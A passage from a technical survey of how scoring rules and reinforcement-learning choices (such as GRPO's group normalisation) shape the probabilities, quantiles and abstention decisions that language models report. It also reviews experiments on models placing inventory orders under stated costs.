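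The definition must restrict which reports count. Otherwise, as Brehmer and Strokorb explain, every statistic could have a complexity of one, because a forecaster could pack several numbers into a single number, for instance by interleaving their digits. One common restriction requires the reports to be identifiable, meaning that there are formulas whose averages over the outcomes are all zero exactly when the reports are right. For the mean m, the formula is m − y.

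Reports that are easy to check in this way can still be hard to elicit. The nth central moment is the average of (Y − m)ⁿ, where m is the mean. The second is the variance, and the third indicates how lopsided the belief is. A claimed mean and nth central moment can be checked together with two averages, the average of y − m and the average of (y − m)ⁿ minus the claimed moment. But *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation* (2026) proves that eliciting the nth central moment takes at least n identifiable reports, and the averages of Y, Y² and so on up to Yⁿ are enough. A trainer who wants the fourth central moment therefore must elicit four numbers, even though an auditor could check the answer with two averages.

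If there are only n possible outcomes, asking for all n probabilities is enough, as *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) observes. The overseer can then calculate any statistic from them, including those that no penalty elicits directly.

### When an honest model fails an audit

An overseer can audit a model's reports by grouping the cases in which it gave the same number and comparing that number with the outcomes. For example, the outcomes of the cases with a report of 10 should have a mean of 10 if the model reports means, or a variance of 10 if it reports variances. Noarov and Roth call a statistic "sensible for calibration" if a forecaster who knows its true value in every case always passes this audit. They prove that these statistics are exactly the elicitable ones, under the regularity conditions in Steinwart's theorem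 and a mild condition on the data.

Grouping cases by report mixes their distributions. Suppose half the jobs in a set always have an outcome of 0 and the other half always have an outcome of 1. A perfectly informed model reports a variance of 0 for every job. An auditor therefore puts all the jobs in one group, finds a variance of 1/4 and concludes that the model is overconfident.

*Three Types of Calibration* adds that a model can still be calibrated for such a statistic, but that calibration and accuracy may then conflict. In the same example, a model that reports 1/4 for every job passes the audit even though every report is wrong.

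For elicitable statistics, Noarov and Roth give a procedure that makes reports approximately calibrated, both overall and within chosen groups, such as jobs of a particular type. The procedure looks for a set of cases that share a report but whose outcomes disagree with it, and corrects the report for those cases. Each correction lowers the average penalty, so the procedure eventually stops. The guarantee requires that the expected penalty's slope increase steadily with the report, without sudden jumps.

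The procedure extends to pairs such as the quantile and the expected shortfall, where the auditor groups cases by both numbers. Suppose half of a set of software changes will certainly cause 2 units of harm, and each of the others has a one-quarter chance of causing 4 units and otherwise causes none. For every change, an honest model reports an expected shortfall of 2, which is the average harm in the worst half of outcomes. An auditor who groups the changes by that number alone finds an expected shortfall of 2.5 across the whole group and concludes that the model understates the harm. If the model also reports the medians, which are 2 for the certain harms and 0 for the gambles, the auditor can separate the two kinds of change. In a large enough sample, the expected shortfall in each group is then 2, as reported.

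## Does reinforcement learning reach the report that theory predicts?

A training program adjusts the model a little at a time instead of calculating the best report directly, so the model's final reports also depend on how the program turns scores into adjustments. One common step, group normalisation, can discard the reward differences that were supposed to determine the report.

### From rewards to updates

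Policy-gradient methods make a response more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. The baseline is an estimate of the reward the model usually gets on that prompt, and the difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline makes training less noisy, and doesn't change the average direction of the update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored.

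Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also samples a group, but it subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

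*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that subtracting the group mean only shrinks the average update, to 7/8 of its size for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier because the standard deviation varies from group to group.

When every response is either right or wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, standard GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt. Without the division, it maximises the average of p itself. With the division, a small improvement on a prompt with a success rate of 1% or 99% counts five times as much as the same improvement at 50%. A right answer is still the best response to every prompt, and the change may matter little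 in practice. He and colleagues trained a model on right-or-wrong rewards and measured an accuracy of 58.5% with the division and 58.2% without it.

Groups whose responses are all right or all wrong produce no update. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantages are biased when only the remaining groups are considered, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not remove it.

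The division does more damage when the size of a reward carries information, as it does under a proper scoring rule or a lopsided penalty.

### A proper score that produced false certainty

Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model saw only the category and chose a probability between 1% and 99%. Its reward was the log score, so the best report was the category's true rate. Training with PPO, RLOO or unnormalised GRPO produced reports close to that rate. Standard GRPO produced reports of 99% for categories with a rate above one half and 1% for those below it.

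Bereket and Leskovec then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from a real experiment in which biologists had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes in cells, one gene at a time. The model stated the probability that reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene expression. They selected equal numbers of strong and weak effects, and tested the model on genes it had not seen in training.

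The table shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after sorting the reports into ten bins.

| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulation | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
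| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

Accuracy depends only on whether the report is above or below 50%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. It did show up in the log score, which training was meant to raise. In the gene experiment, standard GRPO's log score on validation data began to fall early in training.

This happens because GRPO scores every report in a group against the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's reports all lie close to 70%. If the event happens, raising the report increases the log score by 1.43 (1/0.7) per unit of probability. If it doesn't happen, raising the report decreases the log score by 3.33 (1/0.3) per unit. The loss is larger but rarer, so the two effects cancel on average (0.7 × 1.43 = 0.3 × 3.33) and a report of 70% stays where it is.

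Normalisation removes this balance. The rewards within a group are about 2.3 times (3.33/1.43) as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that difference. Each group now pushes the report equally hard, up if the event happened and down if it didn't. Since the event happens 70% of the time, the report rises until it reaches the top of the scale. Absolute error creates the same incentive.

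Bereket and Leskovec calculated that standard GRPO's advantages are nearly correct when the model picks probabilities uniformly, but increasingly favour overconfident reports as its reports become concentrated. The Brier score gave a similar pattern in their calculations, although they didn't train a model with it. They also varied clipping, a feature of PPO and GRPO that limits how much a single batch can change the model, and found that it made almost no difference in the simulation.

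### A target that moves with the report

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend this analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. They prove that, in large groups, standard GRPO adjusts the reports as if the belief in outcome k were

q̃ₖ = [qₖ/(σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ [qⱼ/(σⱼ + ε)].

Here qₖ is the model's actual belief in outcome k, σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards that its various reports would receive if k happened, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is a belief tilted by a weight of 1/(σₖ + ε) on each outcome, like the tilted beliefs that outcome weights produce.

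Suppose the model believes an event is 70% likely, and the standard deviation of its rewards is 0.1 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. If we ignore ε, the two terms are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.3 = 1, so the target is 7/8, or 87.5%.

When a grader chooses the outcome weights, an overseer who knows them can recover the belief from the report. That doesn't work here because the weights depend on the model's current reports. For reports clustered tightly around x, under either the log or the Brier score, the two standard deviations are in the ratio (1 − x) to x. A model that believes 70% and reports 70% then has a target of 84.5%. Once it reports 84.5%, its target is 92.7%. The target is always above the report for beliefs above 50% and below it for beliefs below 50%.

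With three or more outcomes, normalisation can exaggerate the differences between probabilities, flatten them or shift probability from one outcome to another. Ye and colleagues prove that it exaggerates the differences if more likely outcomes have smaller reward spreads. Their formula gives the direction of the update at one moment, with the model's evidence held fixed, and doesn't predict where a training run will end.

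The effect was tested by training GLM-4.5-Air, a language model that searched archived news and then forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. Two runs used the Brier score as the reward and two used the log score, and one run in each pair included normalisation. The table shows each run's Brier score on 230 test events. The score ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Training reward | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
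|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 in the paper's main evaluation, so training with normalisation appears to have made the forecasts worse. The two models in each pair didn't differ significantly in how often they gave the true outcome the highest probability.

Unusable answers, which each received the worst possible score, account for roughly half of the first gap. With the Brier reward, the normalised model gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the other model. The log-score runs had almost equal numbers (10 and 13), so nearly all of their gap comes from the stated probabilities. Ye and colleagues found that both normalised models stated probabilities that were too extreme.

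### What normalisation does to a lopsided penalty

The same reasoning applies to estimates of quantities, though these experiments didn't test it. Suppose a model gives several estimates for the 10-hour task, all close to 30 hours, under a penalty nine times heavier for underestimates. Each extra hour in an estimate raises its reward by 9 if the task takes longer than all the estimates, and lowers it by 1 if the task takes less time than any of them. The rewards are nine times as spread out in the first case, so dividing them by their standard deviation cancels the nine-to-one ratio.

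The update then depends only on whether the job is more likely to run over the estimates or under them. When the estimates are at 30 hours, the job is more likely to run under, so the estimates fall and settle near the median. The model would report about 10 hours instead of 36.0. With squared error, it would also report about 10 hours, instead of the mean of 16.5.

This calculation assumes that the trainer compares every estimate in a group with the same recorded time, and that the estimates are close together relative to the range of times the job might take. If some estimates are above the recorded time and others below it, their normalised rewards still partly reflect the ratio. But an overseer who knows only the penalty could read a report of 10 hours as a 90% quantile when it is close to a median.

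### How the penalty for errors cancels

In abstention training, the responses in a group can have different outcomes, since a model may give several different answers to one question. He and colleagues show that the size of the error penalty can still disappear. Suppose a group contains only two distinct rewards, and a share ρ of the responses gets the higher one. The normalised advantages are

higher reward: √((1 − ρ)/ρ)

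lower reward: −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Neither formula contains the rewards, so in a group with three right answers and five wrong ones, the advantages are 1.29 and −0.77 whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 1,000.

A group with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserves some of the information. The table shows the advantages in a group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. A right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0.

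| Response | Normalised, penalty 1 | Normalised, penalty 9 | Mean subtracted only, penalty 1 | Mean subtracted only, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 6.38 |
| Abstention | 0.44 | 1.15 | 0.38 | 5.38 |
| Wrong | −0.73 | −0.77 | −0.63 | −3.63 |

With normalisation, a ninefold penalty hardly changes the signal against wrong answers. It mainly strengthens the signal for abstaining, which becomes nearly as strong as the signal for a right answer. Without normalisation, the signal against wrong answers is almost six times as strong as before.

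Normalising rewards within a group can move the abstention threshold. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. If one response is an answer and the other an abstention, the update favours answering whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so the threshold is 50% regardless of the penalty.

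Larger groups can bring the threshold closer to the intended one. Suppose the penalty is 9, which should give a threshold of 90%, and each sampled answer to a question has the same independent chance of being right. A model that nearly always answers would start to favour abstaining only when that chance fell below about 74% in groups of eight, or about 82% in groups of 16. For a model that nearly always abstains, the threshold is 50% at both group sizes, because an informative group usually contains one answer among abstentions and so has only two distinct rewards. With a penalty of 1, the threshold stays at the intended 50%, because the rewards for right and wrong answers are equally far from the reward for abstaining.

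Training can bring a model close to a shifted target. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* examines a reward with a bonus for diverse responses, which keeps the model using two different answers. In theory, normalisation should move the balance between the two answers by up to 0.19. Models with 9 billion parameters, trained with normalisation in groups of four and eight, finished within 0.01 of the predicted balance. They reached the target of the update used in training, which differed from the target of the reward.

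### One penalty for each model

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B using standard GRPO with an error penalty of 1, which gives a threshold of 50%. They used factual questions from CRAG and supplied retrieved documents with each one. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of all responses, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. When they instead gave abstentions the same reward as errors, the model almost stopped abstaining and answered 39.5% of the questions wrongly.

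In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each error penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. One set of experiments used Qwen3.5-4B and hard problems from the MATH benchmark.

A model that follows its threshold should have an accuracy at or above that threshold on the questions it answers, but most models that answer well would pass this test. A stricter test uses the questions that a model stops answering when its threshold rises. Its accuracy on those questions should lie between the old threshold and the new one. The last column below estimates this accuracy from the changes in right and wrong answers from one row to the next.

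| Training | Predicted threshold | Abstained | Right when answering | Right on questions given up since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, abstention earns −0.5 | 25% | 15% | 68% | – |
| Abstention earns 0 | 50% | 24% | 74% | 13% |
| Abstention earns 0.5 | 75% | 34% | 76% | 63% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, error penalty 0 | 0% | about 0% | 89% | – |
| Error penalty 1 | 50% | 6% | 93% | 16% |
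| Error penalty 10 | 91% | 34% | 96% | 88% |

Three of the four estimates fall in the predicted range. The fourth is 13%, below its predicted range of 25% to 50%. This suggests that the model in the first row, which lost half a point for abstaining, answered many questions on which its chance of being right was below even its low threshold. The estimates are rough because the rows are separately trained models, which may also differ in how well they answer.

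The results support the prediction that heavier penalties lead to more abstention, and they are broadly consistent with the predicted thresholds. They can't confirm an exact threshold, though. Theory predicts a threshold of 91% for a penalty of 10, but a model with a threshold of 89% could have given almost the same results.

### One model for many penalties

Training a separate model for every penalty is expensive, and users may want to set the threshold themselves. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to train a single model for all thresholds, called Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, the researchers drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the error penalty to match. But the model's abstention and error rates hardly changed with the stated threshold.

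He and colleagues reproduced this failure with standard GRPO and groups of eight. On validation questions, the abstention rates for stated targets of 10%, 50% and 90% were almost the same throughout training. Most groups had only one or two distinct rewards, so the penalty's size usually didn't affect the update. Groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 doubled the compute needed for sampling, but the model still didn't distinguish the targets.

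The paper's own method, RLEC, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This restores the penalty's effect, but the penalty grows steeply at high targets, from 9 at 90% to 99 at 99%, so questions with high targets can dominate the updates and make training unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the threshold unchanged. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the influence of high targets starts strong and then weakens.

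The table shows average results on eight benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way, with right and wrong answers as shares of all questions.

| Stated target | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 55% | 26% | 68% |
| 90% | 49% | 41% | 10% | 81% |

Raising the target removed about three fifths of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones. About 46% of the removed answers were right, which is within the predicted range of 10% to 90%, but a range that wide makes this a weak test. Of the remaining answers, 81% were right, which is below the target, so either the model's confidence was not calibrated or it did not follow the threshold.

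The model did better on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems. He and colleagues varied the target one percentage point at a time and sampled 1,024 answers per problem for each target. Abstention rose steadily with the target, and accuracy on answered problems generally met or exceeded the target. The pattern continued up to a target of 95%, although training had used no target above 90%.

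Restoring normalisation while leaving the rest of RLEC unchanged made the abstention rates for different targets nearly coincide again, which is good evidence that normalisation was enough to cause the failure. But the rates also nearly coincided without normalisation when b was fixed at 1 throughout training. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. Removing normalisation was therefore necessary in these experiments but not sufficient, even though all these versions have the same best policy in theory.

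### Optimisation, capacity and self-knowledge

A model can miss its threshold because training fails to find the best policy. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without group normalisation, to train a model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With an error penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which earns a reward of 0. Another copy, trained with a penalty of 10, was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered and would have earned an average of 0.56 under the penalty of 20. The model was therefore capable of a much better policy than the one it learned with the heavier penalty.

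The model trained with a penalty of 10 also came close to always abstaining. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, a heavy penalty makes abstaining the better choice. But a model that always abstains gets the same reward for every response, so it receives no signal if its answers become accurate enough to be worth giving.

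A model might also be too small to represent a different policy for every threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a penalty chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalties acted partly as noise in the reward during training.

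Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation, because RLEC's model was about the same size and its abstention rate changed by 30 points. RLEC doesn't show what went wrong in the earlier experiment, though. If Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO for MATH, as they did for the puzzles, normalisation can't have been the cause.

Even a model that follows its threshold perfectly will answer too often if it overestimates its chance of being right. The model trained by He and colleagues seems to have had this problem on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. It could answer only about 5% of them correctly. They scored the model at ten targets t from 0% to 90%, giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Its average score was −0.107, so it would have done better by always abstaining. The same model scored 0.264 on HotpotQA, which was part of its training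 data. A larger version, with 30 billion parameters, still scored −0.132 on SimpleQA-Verified.

Wei and colleagues' model had similar trouble with unfamiliar questions. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, it was right on 49% of the questions it answered with retrieved documents and 34% of those it answered without them, both below its 50% threshold. On CRAG, the benchmark it was trained on, the figures were 74% and 70%.

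These gaps may mean that the models misjudged their chances of being right, or that a threshold learned on one kind of question didn't carry over to another. Asking for a probability along with each decision would help separate the two explanations. If a model reported a 30% chance of being right and answered anyway, it would not be applying its threshold. If it reported 80% on questions where it was right 34% of the time, it would be overestimating its accuracy, and a heavier penalty would not correct that.

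## Do language models give the number that stated costs call for?

A user can state the costs of errors in the prompt and leave the model to work out the best number to report. Researchers have tested this mainly with inventory problems, in which the most profitable order size is a known quantile of demand. The results are easier to interpret if we first know what a model's numbers represent when the prompt doesn't mention costs.

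### One distribution, several answers

A model trained to predict the next token in text that contains numbers learns a distribution over those numbers, one token at a time. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) analyses a model that writes numbers in binary digits. If the model is flexible enough and training finds the best fit, the learned distribution approaches the true one as the data and the number of digits grow together. Each extra digit cuts the error from coarse rounding to a quarter but doubles the error from having few examples of each possible number.

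Software must then turn the distribution into an answer. Suppose a model's distribution for the 10-hour task matches the lognormal belief.

| How the software produces the answer | Statistic | Answer (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | none | between 5.1 and 19.6 half the time |
| Single most likely answer | mode | 3.7 |
| Middle of many samples | median | 10.0 |
| Average of many samples | mean | 16.5 |
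| Value that 90% of samples fall at or below | 90% quantile | 36.0 |

Chatbots usually give one sample. On this task, a single sample has an expected squared error of 934, twice that of the mean, because the sample varies as much as the outcome does.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, approximates the mode but can miss it. Suppose a model gives 8 hours a 30% chance and each whole number from 10 to 19 a 7% chance. If it writes one digit at a time, it starts with a 1, because 70% of the probability is on numbers that start with 1, and ends up with an answer that has a 7% chance instead of 8.

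Averaging has a different weakness because, as Song and Bahri point out, a model may occasionally write an absurdly large number. If one sample in 1,000 were 10,000 hours, the mean for the 10-hour task would rise from 16.5 to about 26 hours, while the median would stay at about 10.

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that a model's answer should be chosen to suit the penalty used to score it. In their example, a model reads a product review and gives one star a 30% chance, three stars 30% and five stars 40%. Greedy decoding picks the most likely rating, five, but the median, three, has the lowest expected absolute error. On Amazon reviews, using the median of 16 samples instead of greedy decoding cut the average error of the smallest PaLM-2 model from 0.495 to 0.474 stars. The benefit shrank as models grew, and the largest model's error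 fell only from 0.294 to 0.291. PaLM-2 is now of historical interest.

Training can also target the average directly. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) fine-tuned models that grade other models' answers from 1 to 5. When the right grade is 1, ordinary next-token training penalises a grade of 5 no more than a grade of 2. TRACT adds a squared-error penalty on the probability-weighted average of the grades, and the model then reports that average. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised the average correlation with the reference grades from 0.557 to 0.650.

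TRACT's model writes out its reasoning before grading, so the average is conditional on that reasoning. An overseer who wants to measure a reasoning model's uncertainty by sampling would have to resample the reasoning as well as the final number. Once the model has written that a job should take about 12 hours, nearly all the probability may be on 12, and resampling only the final number will show little spread.

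A model's internal activations carry information about several of these statistics before it writes a digit. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained small networks, called probes, on the activations of Llama-2-7B after it had read a time series. The probes predicted the mean and median of 100 sampled continuations with a mean squared error of 0.006, for series between −1 and 1, and the greedy answer with an error of 0.015. Other probes, trained with the lopsided linear penalty at seven quantile levels, tracked how widely the samples varied. All of these probes predict what the model would write, which may differ from how often each outcome really occurs.

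### Ordering with stated costs

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) told GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B that a product sold for 12 francs, that leftovers were worthless and that demand was uniformly distributed between 1 and 300. When a unit cost 3 francs, each missed sale lost 9 francs of profit and each leftover lost 3, so the best order was the 75% quantile of demand, 225 units. When a unit cost 9 francs, the best order was the 25% quantile, 75 units.

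In each of 15 rounds, the models placed an order, explained it, and then received feedback on the actual demand and their profit. Liu and colleagues ran each condition ten times with different demand sequences, and repeated the experiment with normal and right-skewed demand. The table shows average orders, with human figures from an experiment that Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000.

| | Uniform, unit cost 3 | Uniform, unit cost 9 | Normal, unit cost 3 | Normal, unit cost 9 | Skewed, unit cost 3 | Skewed, unit cost 9 |
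|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 184 | 117 | 165 | 135 |
| Humans | 177 | 134 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 181 | 176 | 168 | 164 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 170 | 158 | 166 | 139 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | 154 | 154 | 145 | 147 |

People order too little when margins are high and too much when they are low, a pattern called the pull-to-centre effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models have the same bias, sometimes more strongly. But with uniform demand, GPT-4 and GPT-4o hardly responded to the costs. From the high-margin to the low-margin rounds, the best order fell by 150 units, but GPT-4 reduced its order by only 7, compared with 43 for the human participants. Its low-margin order of 175 was also above the average demand of about 150, so it had moved from the average in the wrong direction. This happened even when the low-margin rounds came first,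 so habits from the high-margin rounds can't fully explain it.

GPT-4's two orders are the 61% and 58% quantiles of demand. An overseer who assumed they minimized expected cost would infer that a missed sale cost about 1.5 times as much as a leftover in the first case and 1.4 times as much in the second. The stated ratios were 3 and one third.

The two errors also had very different effects on profit. At a unit cost of 3 francs, ordering 182 units every round would reduce expected profit by only about 4%. At a unit cost of 9 francs, ordering 175 would lose about 84 francs a round on average, whereas ordering 75 would earn about 114.

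With normal demand and high margins, GPT-4's order was within 3 units of the optimal one. This is weak evidence that it calculated the quantile, since it ordered almost the same amount in three other conditions. With skewed demand, GPT-4o's orders were close to both optima, but it could not have calculated them exactly because the prompt gave only an approximate mean, a range and a description of the distribution's shape.

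The models also reacted to random changes in demand. After one round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units when the best order was 75, and explained that it was balancing profit against inventory risk. In one set of runs with uniform demand, it moved its order towards the latest demand after every error in its largest quarter. Humans did so after 17% of such errors. The prompt gave the demand distribution, so the latest demand didn't help predict the next one.

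### Giving the model the formula

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues put the formula for the best order in the prompt and changed the range of demand to 901–1,200, where every possible order makes a profit. With uniform demand, the best orders were 1,125 and 975. GPT-4o ordered 1,126 and 976, GPT-4 ordered 1,112 and 980, and LLaMA-8B ordered about 1,001 in both cases. GPT-4o's earlier errors therefore seem to have come largely from not applying the formula unprompted, although the comparison is imperfect because the demand range also changed.

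GPT-4 sometimes changed an answer it had calculated. In one response, it worked out an order of 225, then reduced it to 210 to lower the risk of a surplus. Liu and colleagues attribute the models' different errors to their architectures, but they compared only three models, which also differ in size, training data and much else.

### Other ordering tests

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measure how far an order moves from average demand towards the best order. They define an anchoring factor α by

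order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

A factor of 0 means the order is the best one, 1 means it equals average demand, and above 1 means it is on the other side of average demand from the best order. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's orders for uniform demand have factors of about 0.57 at high margins and 1.33 at low margins. The human factors are about 0.65 and 0.78.

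In Zhao and colleagues' high-margin test, GPT-4o had factors of 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the problem, and DeepSeek-V3 had a factor of 1.375. GPT-4.1 did better, at 0.405, but made only about 60% of the necessary adjustment. A prompt that encouraged careful reflection reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's factor from 0.7 to 0.255.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. But large orders do well in a high-margin test, so a model that always orders a lot can appear to follow the costs. In a separate supply-chain game, the same model amplified swings in demand more than any other model tested, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to overestimating demand. A low-margin test would show whether it orders less when the costs call for it.

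Zhao and colleagues measured the correlation between each order and the previous demand, and found that models chased recent demand less than humans did. Liu and colleagues instead counted how often orders moved towards the previous demand, and found that models chased it more than humans did.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 models the tasks from nine published experiments on human decisions, including Schweitzer and Cachon's. On that task, nine of the models ordered significantly too little at high margins and significantly too much at low ones. A model that always ordered 150 units whatever the costs would make the same errors, so the result confirms the direction of the errors but doesn't show that the models partly adjust for costs, as people do.

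### Do newer models still get it wrong?

Zhang and colleagues left out dedicated reasoning models, and the newest models in the other two studies date from 2025. No published ordering experiment appears to cover models released in 2026, so we don't know whether the pull towards the middle persists. Current models can easily calculate a quantile of a uniform distribution, but they may not do so without being given the formula, or may not keep the answer once they have it.

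*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compares reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from four families on 30 tests of cognitive bias. The reasoning model was not less biased in any family, and the average difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the models' answers moved in the opposite direction to the usual human bias, but anchoring was an exception. That exception is relevant because anchoring on average demand is a common explanation for the pull towards the middle.

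In *LLM-SAA* (2026), models supply a distribution of demand instead of an order, and an optimiser calculates the order from it. Across 300 items, the resulting decisions for all four models were about as good on average as those from a random baseline, though much better in the worst case. A correct calculation can therefore still give a poor order if the distribution is poor. Liu and colleagues removed this problem by stating the distribution in the prompt.

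Ordering tests measure whether a model can work out the best report from stated costs, not what it would learn from being trained on them. A model can learn to report the right quantile without knowing the formula, and a model that applies the formula perfectly when the prompt states the costs may still give medians when it doesn't.

### Training on numerical errors

A direct test would be to train a language model to write estimates, penalising underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, and then check whether 90% of outcomes on new cases fall at or below its estimates. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test.

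The closest study is *From Critic to Confidence* by Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to estimate the carbohydrates in a described meal and the price of an appliance. One reward was the negative absolute error, for which the best report is the median. Another gave full credit for estimates within 7.5 grams or $5 of the true value and none otherwise, so the best report is the middle of the 15-gram or $10 range most likely to contain the true value.

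The first reward led to lower average absolute errors than the second. Dhaliwal and colleagues attribute this to the first reward's richer training signal, since an all-or-nothing reward gives a near miss and a wild guess the same score. But different reports maximize the two rewards, so even a model trained perfectly on the all-or-nothing reward could have a higher average absolute error. Counting how many true values fell below the estimates would help separate the two explanations.

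This set-up would suit a test of lopsided penalties because it uses PPO, which avoids the group normalisation that can cancel a nine-to-one ratio. Dhaliwal and colleagues also use the reward predictions of PPO's second model to measure confidence. With a lopsided reward, those predictions would give the overseer the expected penalty for each estimate.

Several projects have trained language models with the lopsided linear penalty, but they haven't applied it to the numbers the models write. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) replaces the layer that produces text with one that outputs several quantiles, and *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) extends this approach with special quantile tokens and data on similar items. Training in both can follow the slope of the penalty directly, whereas reinforcement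 learning on written numbers can use only the scores of sampled answers. *ORPR* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with a loss that treats overstocking and understocking differently, but it trains stocking decisions and also rewards improvements on a reference decision, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cost ratio on an estimate.

Training on numerical errors can also change what an overseer learns from repeated samples. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to predict properties of molecules and the speed and memory use of computer programs. They then built 90% ranges from each model's samples, adjusted the widths with the same procedure for every method, and measured how far the share of true values inside the ranges fell from 90%. The average gap was 15 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning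 and 42 after reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward. Ranges that are too wide can produce a gap of at most 10 points, so gaps this large come mainly from ranges that are too narrow.

A squared-error reward pushes every sample towards the same best report, even when the outcome is very uncertain. Park and colleagues reduced the gap to 3 points by scoring a group of samples as a distribution, so that variation among them can be rewarded. A lopsided linear reward on single answers should also narrow the samples, but around a quantile. For the 10-hour task, a model trained with nine-to-one penalties would then write about 36 hours nearly every time, and the overseer could no longer find the median by sampling.

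## What do models' estimates of their own success, time and cost express?

Suppose a trainer asks a model before each task whether it can succeed, and later checks the answer. A false "yes" is penalized by b and a false "no" by a. The model should say "yes" only if it believes its chance of success is above b/(a + b). If the penalty for a false "yes" is nine times the penalty for a false "no", the threshold is 90%. If the penalties are reversed, it is 10%.

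The same calibrated beliefs can make a model look modest or boastful, depending on the training penalty. Suppose a model faces four equally common kinds of task, on which its chances of success are 20%, 60%, 85% and 95%. Training with the heavier penalty for overclaiming teaches it to claim only the 95% tasks. An evaluator who sees it turn down tasks it would get right 85% of the time may suspect it of hiding its ability. Training with the reverse penalty teaches it to claim all four kinds, and it then fails on 35% of the tasks.

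### What counts as being able

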